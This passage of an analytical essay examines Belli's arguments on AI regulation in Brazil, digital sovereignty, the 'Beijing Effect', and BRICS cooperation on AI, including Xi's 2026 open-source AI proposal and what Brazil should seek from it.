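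Belli and colleagues object to passing a law without the staff, money and local knowledge to make it work, whether or not its text comes from abroad. This is not an argument against European rules themselves. The bill's main faults were vagueness and conflict with a Brazilian law that itself has, in their words, "strong European inspiration". They also advise Brazilian legislators to take note of the specificity of foreign frameworks.

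Congress has since turned to a different text, Bill 2338/2023, which appears to address part of their complaint. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis of the version that went to the Senate floor, explains that the bill exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but only if developers respect data protection, consumer and environmental law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights into Brazil's AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law* reports that members of the data protection council, an advisory body, have also pressed for consistency between the AI bill and the LGPD.

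The bill is still not law. After the Senate approved it in December 2024, Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, predicted that it would be enacted within the year. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed the vote in June 2026, saying that progress depended on talks with the Senate. By July the vote had been postponed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay rights holders.

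The Chamber has moved faster on a separate competition bill, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reported its passage on 4 December, and the Senate must now decide. If the bill becomes law, it may do more to limit private sovereignty than the AI bill would, because it targets the power of particular companies.

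### What Belli keeps from European law

Belli accepts much of what European law contains. *Good and Bad Practices in AI Regulation*, his slides for the Council of Europe, lists three areas of convergence: transparency, fairness, and data protection and security by design, which means building safeguards into a system from the start. He recommends that countries use their existing laws, test policy prototypes and concentrate on implementation. The BRICS data protection laws also have a common core. All of them let people see and correct their data and withdraw their consent to its use.

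Belli objects to treating Western systems as the standard for everyone else. In *Understanding the BRICS countries, their digital cooperation*, Belli (2025) calls the Western combination of rule of law, democracy and human rights valuable, but not necessarily the best option or the right yardstick. In the same chapter, he admits that the human rights record of some BRICS members is "far from stellar" and warns that unchecked government access to personal data threatens the rule of law, due process and individual rights.

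These are largely the standards that a European critic would apply. Belli is right to apply them, but doing so weakens his objection to judging BRICS countries by European or American rules. He can still reasonably argue that countries can meet the same standards with different institutions.

### The Beijing Effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels Effect". Belli and Chang argue that China's approach to data governance is starting to have a comparable "Beijing Effect", a term they take from Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz. They attribute this to China's lead in promoting cybersecurity and digital sovereignty, its success in treating data as a factor of production, the digital infrastructure it exports, and its diplomatic campaigns to promote its model.

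According to Belli and Chang, the Brussels Effect works mainly when other countries transplant European policy, while the Beijing Effect also works through the undersea cables, 5G networks, cloud servers and online platforms that companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba supply. The design of these systems can enforce rules automatically, without the host country adopting any Chinese law. Belli and Chang describe this as private sovereignty, which extends the Chinese state's sovereignty "by proxy" unless the host country regulates the companies effectively.

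Their evidence that Chinese rules already influence Europe is weaker. They say that the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, took the personal liability of executives directly from China's Cybersecurity Law. They also see China's data exchanges, which are regulated markets for data, as an evident inspiration for Europe's "data spaces". But they acknowledge that the European legislation on data spaces never mentions the Chinese exchanges and has a different rationale. Similar rules could have arisen independently, so the European rules' resemblance to earlier Chinese ones is not enough to show borrowing.

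Belli's objection to copying also applies to China's rules. They work alongside large domestic technology companies, local governments that compete to support those companies, and a powerful central regulator. A country that copied the rules without these would be in the same position as one that copied the AI Act. Buying Chinese infrastructure could be worse, because the equipment would have rules built into it that no parliament had voted on. Belli and Chang point to this danger in their account of sovereignty "by proxy", but they conclude by presenting China's model as a possible reference for other countries, especially in the Global South, and do not warn against copying it.

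A smaller country could adopt China's general idea of pairing regulation with industrial policy. That would be consistent with Belli's argument, provided the country regulated its Chinese suppliers as firmly as its American ones.

### Common problems and the cost of rules

Defenders of European-style rules can reply that these rules spread because countries face the same problems, such as opaque automated decisions, discrimination and powerful foreign companies. It therefore makes sense for governments to look at a law that already addresses them. On this view, legislators who borrow from the AI Act are not submitting to Brussels, because they can simplify its elaborate supervision, which has to work across 27 countries, and choose technical standards and regulators that suit their own country.

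Brazil's experience partly supports this reply. Gaspar and Belli write that pressure to ease data flows with other countries was never a major reason for the LGPD, although Brazil's wish to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did help. Years of public debate then changed the draft considerably. Gaspar and Belli think other non-European countries typically debated their laws for less time and cared more about digital trade with Europe, so the same European text can spread for different reasons. The EU also has its own motives. Belli and colleagues quote the European Commission's aim, in proposing the AI Act, to "help shape global norms and standards".

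A rule that Europe wants to export may still be a good rule for Brazil. Belli's argument counts against adopting it unchanged, which few of its defenders would recommend. The main disagreement is about priorities, since Belli thinks governments that concentrate on regulation will neglect the other seven enablers.

Other opponents of EU-style rules think such rules burden innovation, and Belli shares a little of this concern. In 2022, he and his colleagues warned that overly general duties could be excessive for smaller businesses, and that another Brazilian bill's proposal for human oversight of every automated decision could be needlessly burdensome. But while those critics usually want fewer rules, Belli would keep strict duties on risky systems and add public support for domestic developers, because he expects light regulation to strengthen the companies that already dominate.

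The innovation objection is strongest where the state is weak. A large foreign company can afford lawyers to handle a complicated law, but a local start-up may not be able to, and an understaffed regulator may be slow to tell either of them what the law requires. Strict rules could then entrench the large foreign companies Belli worries about. His emphasis on implementation suggests an answer, which is to start with the few duties a regulator can enforce.

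### One Global South perspective or several?

Belli often presents his argument as one for the Global South, or the Global Majority, as he now prefers to call it. He explains that the newer term emphasizes population over geography, and that power over data does not always follow old colonial lines. Although the term describes who these countries are, it is not evidence that they want the same rules.

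The BRICS countries' data protection laws differ considerably. China and Russia require companies to store personal data domestically, Brazil and South Africa do not, and India generally allows transfers abroad but makes exceptions for areas such as payments and insurance. Russia and China give broad powers to regulators inside the government, whereas South Africa's regulator answers to the National Assembly. The rules on children also vary. Brazil treats people under 12 as children, China requires parental consent below 14, and India does not let anyone under 18 consent. Gaspar and Belli expect the group's new members to add to these differences.

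The countries also have different interests in private sovereignty. They may all dislike taking rules from Brussels or from American companies, but China is home to some of the companies that set rules in other countries through the systems they supply. Brazil and South Africa mostly buy these systems from abroad, and a rule that gave them more control over foreign suppliers would also apply to Huawei and Alibaba.

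## Belli's case for South–South cooperation and what BRICS has done

Belli thinks countries of the Global South should pool resources and bargain together, because hardly any can build a full AI industry alone. He made this case in August 2026 in a report for the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh. In *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, Belli and Bhinder put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 80 per cent and describe cloud computing as an oligopoly of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A medium-sized country negotiating alone has little leverage over such companies.

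The case for South–South cooperation predates modern AI. Belli cites the 1990 report of the South Commission, a group of leaders and experts from developing countries chaired by Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania. The commission urged developing countries to rely more on themselves and one another, to cooperate in trade, finance and technology, and to negotiate as a group with richer countries.

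Belli calls his own version "cooperative digital sovereignty". In the DCO report, this means that states and societies can understand, build, govern and benefit from digital and AI systems, partly through open-source technology, compatible systems and trusted partners. His earlier definition of AI sovereignty mentioned only countries. The newer one adds societies and the idea of benefiting from AI, which partly addresses Joshi's question about whom sovereignty is for.

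The model for this cooperation is the internet, in which separately run networks connect through common standards. Belli and Bhinder admit that the internet's open standards did not stop a few companies from dominating the services built on them. They conclude that countries have to choose carefully where in the AI industry to insist on openness.

Ahmad Bhinder is the DCO's digital policy and intelligence director, and the report recommends a standing DCO platform to coordinate this work. The report's claim that the DCO is "uniquely positioned" to help therefore needs support from someone outside the organisation.

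### Five things to share

Belli's Carnegie essay, published a month later, lists ways countries could work together, including shared computing. Several countries would pay for a data centre, or link their existing ones, and divide the computing time, so that their researchers could train and run models without renting everything from an American cloud company. In an example from the DCO report, a medium-sized state funds its own research centres and AI specialists but gets its computing from a regional supercomputer or several cloud providers. The chips would still come from the same few manufacturers, so shared computing would reduce dependence on cloud companies more than on chipmakers.

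Joint procurement could help with the chips. Governments that order together are a bigger customer and could insist on lower prices, the right to audit a system, or a guarantee that they can move their data elsewhere. They would still need a supplier willing to compete for the order.

Belli also wants federated data. Each country would keep control of its data, and common formats would let researchers work across the collections. Developers could then build models for local languages and needs instead of adapting ones trained mostly on foreign data. Federation seems to suit BRICS in particular, because China and Russia require companies to store personal data domestically.

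Open standards make it cheaper to change supplier. The other proposals also depend on them, because linked data centres and federated data will not work if the systems are incompatible.

Part of the money would come from development banks, and Belli names the Inter-American, Asian and African development banks and the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded. He and Bhinder favour blended finance, in which public lenders take on some of a project's risk to attract private investors. A country with this funding would have less need to accept a technology company's terms in return for infrastructure. The DCO report adds four enablers to Belli's eight, including access to capital, but Belli returns to eight in his Carnegie essay.

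Shared computing looks like the hardest of these to arrange, because the government hosting a data centre could cut off its partners. Belli, however, thinks that depending on the same infrastructure will reduce friction between countries and give them more reason to cooperate. But he also warns in the same essay about "weaponized interdependence", in which one state turns another's dependence into political leverage. He proposes spreading the risk across several providers and partnerships and keeping some capacity at home. That is sensible, but several smaller facilities lose some of the economies of scale that made pooling attractive.

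Belli concedes that cooperation among unequal and competing states is hard to sustain, but argues that deeper dependence on a few foreign firms will cost more in the long run. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, though it does not remove the temptation to let others pay or to take a better deal from a large supplier. The essay gives the job of organising the cooperation to the UN, the DCO and the development banks, so BRICS is involved only through its bank.

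### How closely the rules must match

Countries that share infrastructure need some common rules, which conflicts with Belli's warning against copying other countries' rules. Belli and Bhinder acknowledge that compatible legal systems put pressure on each country to converge, and that this can reduce its freedom to write its own law.

They propose to converge mainly on technical and procedural matters, such as data formats, testing methods and mutual recognition of test results. Each country would still decide what behaviour to permit or prohibit. For example, Brazil could accept an Indian laboratory's security test without adopting Indian law on facial recognition.

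This works less well for personal data. Belli and Bhinder also want partners to give people similar levels of protection, but protection varies across the BRICS countries. Brazil would have trouble treating Russia's data protection as equivalent to its own because the Russian regulator is part of the government and has broad powers. Requiring similar protection would make cooperation more trustworthy, but it could exclude some BRICS members from the closest forms of cooperation.

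Belli and Bhinder recommend relying more on open-source software and interoperability where trust is limited, so that a country can inspect what it uses and switch to something else if it has to. Open code helps with inspection, but it cannot stop a government from demanding data held on its territory.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

Belli's best evidence that BRICS can shape global rules is the UN convention on cybercrime. Belli (2024) wrote in *BRICS 2024* that the group had supported a UN-led treaty for a decade, and that five years earlier most observers had not taken seriously the idea of the UN adopting a treaty proposed by BRICS countries. He called the convention perhaps one of the greatest products of their joint action on digital policy. Negotiators approved the text by consensus in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it that December.

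Belli's account oversimplifies the history. The 2013 BRICS summit, from which he dates the group's commitment to cybersecurity and digital sovereignty, took place in March, before the first stories about Edward Snowden's revelations of American spying appeared in June. Belli places the summit a few weeks after the revelations, but they cannot have prompted what the leaders agreed there. The members also differed in their commitment to a UN treaty. Russia led the push for it, while Brazil joined the Council of Europe's existing cybercrime convention in 2022, during the UN negotiations.

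The convention shows that a proposal from outside the West can become a UN treaty, although it was approved by consensus and so also had to satisfy American and European negotiators. It is weaker evidence for the kind of cooperation Belli now recommends, because it mostly helps governments investigate crime and exchange evidence, which most of them want to do anyway. It did not require any BRICS member to pay for another's data centre or to run public services on another's computers.

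The convention is Belli's main example of successful BRICS cooperation, but he warned that its scope is "so broad that it could facilitate surveillance and repression". It therefore also shows how sovereignty can serve state control. The DCO report warns more generally that governments can use digital sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance or to favour domestic companies, and it calls these risks "not hypothetical".

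As a safeguard, Belli and Bhinder propose four tests for a policy carried out in the name of sovereignty:

- whether it builds lasting domestic capability;
- whether it protects fundamental rights and competition, instead of entrenching dominant firms or public authorities;
- whether it keeps systems open and makes it possible to switch supplier;
- whether it upholds cybersecurity and data protection.

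The test about rights improves on the three questions in the Carnegie essay, none of which mentions rights. Belli can use it to criticise a policy that strengthens the state in ways that harm its citizens, even if the policy also reduces dependence on foreign companies. But one objection is that he has no way to enforce it, because the governments most likely to fail the test would also have to apply it. BRICS works by consensus, so those governments could block any attempt to make the test a condition of cooperation.

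### The 2025 Leaders' Statement on AI

At their summit in Kazan in October 2024, the BRICS leaders committed for the first time to designing a global framework for data governance, including cross-border data flows. Belli thought the group could make its members' data laws more compatible, and he saw Brazil's turn as host as a chance to promote a kind of digital sovereignty that "promotes development and rejects authoritarianism".

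Brazil hosted the next summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, where the leaders adopted a separate Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. They stressed its importance in the summit's main declaration (BRICS, 2025). In an article for the Brazilian presidency, D’Auria explains that the Statement calls for fair, equitable and inclusive access to AI. It also affirms that all countries, whatever their stage of economic development, have the right to benefit from, develop and use AI. Its guidelines on responsible development and use are meant to support sustainable development and inclusive growth.

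CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges* describes the summit's outcome as an "alternative vision" for digital governance. However, the Statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. A right to develop AI does not give poorer members chips or electricity, and the principles D'Auria describes do not oblige richer members to provide them.

Belli reads BRICS documents mainly as signs of where policy is going. In 2024 he called the group's work "a very interesting predictor of global developments". On that view, the Statement matters even without binding duties because it puts a country's right to develop AI, not only to use it, on the international agenda. That right is close to the centre of his definition of AI sovereignty. He can point to one case, the cybercrime treaty, in which a long-standing BRICS demand became international law,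 but this took about a decade, a long wait for a country that depends on foreign AI now.

### Pune, and BRICS as a "laboratory"

In August 2026 the communications ministers met in Pune, India, and failed to agree on a joint declaration. Lobato (2026), in *BRICS avança em cooperação sobre inteligência artificial, conectividade e segurança digital*, explains that India, as chair, issued its own declaration instead, as the group does when it lacks consensus. The foreign ministers' meeting in May had also ended in a chair's statement, and NDTV reported that one member had entered reservations about part of its paragraph on Yemen. The outcome in Pune shows how easily members can fail to agree even on a non-binding text, but it is not evidence of a dispute about AI, because Lobato does not say what divided the communications ministers.

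The chair's declaration nonetheless contains some practical ideas. India proposed a repository where members would share experience, models and technical materials for digital public infrastructure. It would also be a basis for pilot projects. India also offered to create training centres, and Russia presented an initiative to protect children online. The declaration mentions transparency, data protection, security and reliability in AI. The ministers also worried that AI could widen the gap between technologically strong countries and those that depend on systems developed abroad.

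That gap also exists within BRICS, where China is far ahead of the other members. The group includes both democracies and authoritarian states. Critics can reasonably doubt that countries with such different interests and political systems will build much together.

Belli replies that this diversity makes BRICS a "laboratory". Its members face similar problems with different institutions and levels of wealth, so each can learn from what the others try. This is a good argument for comparing their policies, as CyberBRICS does, and India's repository would make it easier for governments to do the same. It is a weaker argument for expecting joint projects, because countries can learn from one another without agreeing on anything, but to buy chips together they have to agree on a specification, a budget and who gets to use them.

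The objection about diverging interests therefore still applies to shared computing and joint procurement by the whole group. But smaller groups of members could carry out Belli's proposals. For example, Brazil and South Africa could buy computing capacity together, or two or three members could link their research data. They would have less bargaining power than the whole group, but their projects would be more likely to happen.

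### Xi's offer of an open AI community

India hosted the BRICS leaders' summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. Members have many occasions to cooperate. The summit's declaration, as reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), reports more than 400 meetings in thirty Indian cities under the BRICS framework. It also commits the leaders to promoting democracy and human rights "while respecting national circumstances, diversity of national systems and development pathways". That wording lets members sign the same text without settling their political differences.

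The most substantial offer on AI came from China. Xi (2026), in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, said China would be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". He said it would also help members collaborate on large language models and offer them AI training. His other proposals included a BRICS cloud platform, help building smart factories and developing standards, and an alliance for training engineers, with mutual recognition of their qualifications. He had proposed a BRICS initiative on AI and industrialisation the day before, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026).

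Much of this overlaps with Belli's list, which includes open technology, shared infrastructure, common standards and training. China could probably deliver it faster than a group of countries starting from scratch, because it already has the models, cloud companies and engineers. But Xi did not say which parts of the models would be open, who would run the cloud platform or how the members would decide about either.

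The other leaders did not adopt the proposed community as a BRICS project, so it remains a Chinese offer. BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report, notes that the declaration called for international cooperation on accessible, safe and reliable AI but did not explicitly endorse Xi's proposal.

Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) points out that India had proposed its own path between Washington and Beijing at an AI summit in Delhi. India had not yet responded to China's offer when Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) covered it. Xi also invited BRICS countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a group of nearly 30 countries that Beijing set up. This gives China another forum for its plans if BRICS moves slowly. China will also host the next BRICS summit in 2027.

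BRICS members find it easier to agree on the general aim of equitable access to AI, because they can all support it without deciding whose AI it should be. In October 2026, representatives of their parliaments expressed support for equitable access for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

### What Brazil should ask for

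In November 2026 Belli told the Brazilian technology site Canaltech that the benefits of the Chinese proposal will depend on the conditions of the partnership. Fischer (2026) reports in *China quer ampliar IA aberta no BRICS* that Belli wants Brazil to help decide how the initiative works. Brazil could use it to develop its own technology and train professionals.

Belli's Carnegie essay recommends keeping several suppliers so that no single one gains too much leverage. This is also his answer to the objection that Brazil would exchange dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones. He does not assume that a Chinese supplier is safer, and his work with Chang on the Beijing Effect describes how Chinese infrastructure can spread Chinese rules to other countries.

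What "open" means affects how much the community would reduce dependence. Many models described as open are only open-weight, meaning the developer releases the numerical values the model learned in training, but often not the training data or all the code. Belli and Bhinder note that such models usually don't count as open source, although they make it cheaper for latecomers to enter the field. A country that has downloaded the weights can adapt the model and keep running it on its own computers even if the developer later withdraws it. That would give Brazil some of the fallback it needs if foreign suppliers cut off access. However, without the training data and code, Brazilian engineers would find it harder to check the model for hidden faults or build a successor.

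BISEP's *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*, which summarises the Canaltech article, adds that Brazil would need computing infrastructure, data, digital security and skilled staff to develop and operate its own systems. If Brazil lacked the computers and ran the open models on a Chinese cloud, it would lose much of the independence that the downloaded weights could give it. Belli and Bhinder warn more generally that open models can reproduce dependency if a few companies control the computing infrastructure they run on.

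China may also hold back its best technology. BISEP's account of the summit mentions official Chinese commentary suggesting restricting access to the most powerful features of the country's models. BRICS partners might then receive models good enough for many public services but weaker than those available to Chinese firms.

Belli is right that Brazil should help set the terms, but that doesn't explain why China would accept Brazil's terms. Joint bargaining, his general answer to weak negotiating power, works best when the seller is outside the buyers' group, and China, the seller here, is a BRICS member. Brazil would probably do better to agree its demands with India, South Africa and other buyers first. These could include downloadable models, licences that allow anyone to modify them, and freedom to run them on any company's hardware. Without such terms, Brazil could still use whatever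 models China releases publicly, but it would have good reason to keep sensitive data off the shared cloud platform.
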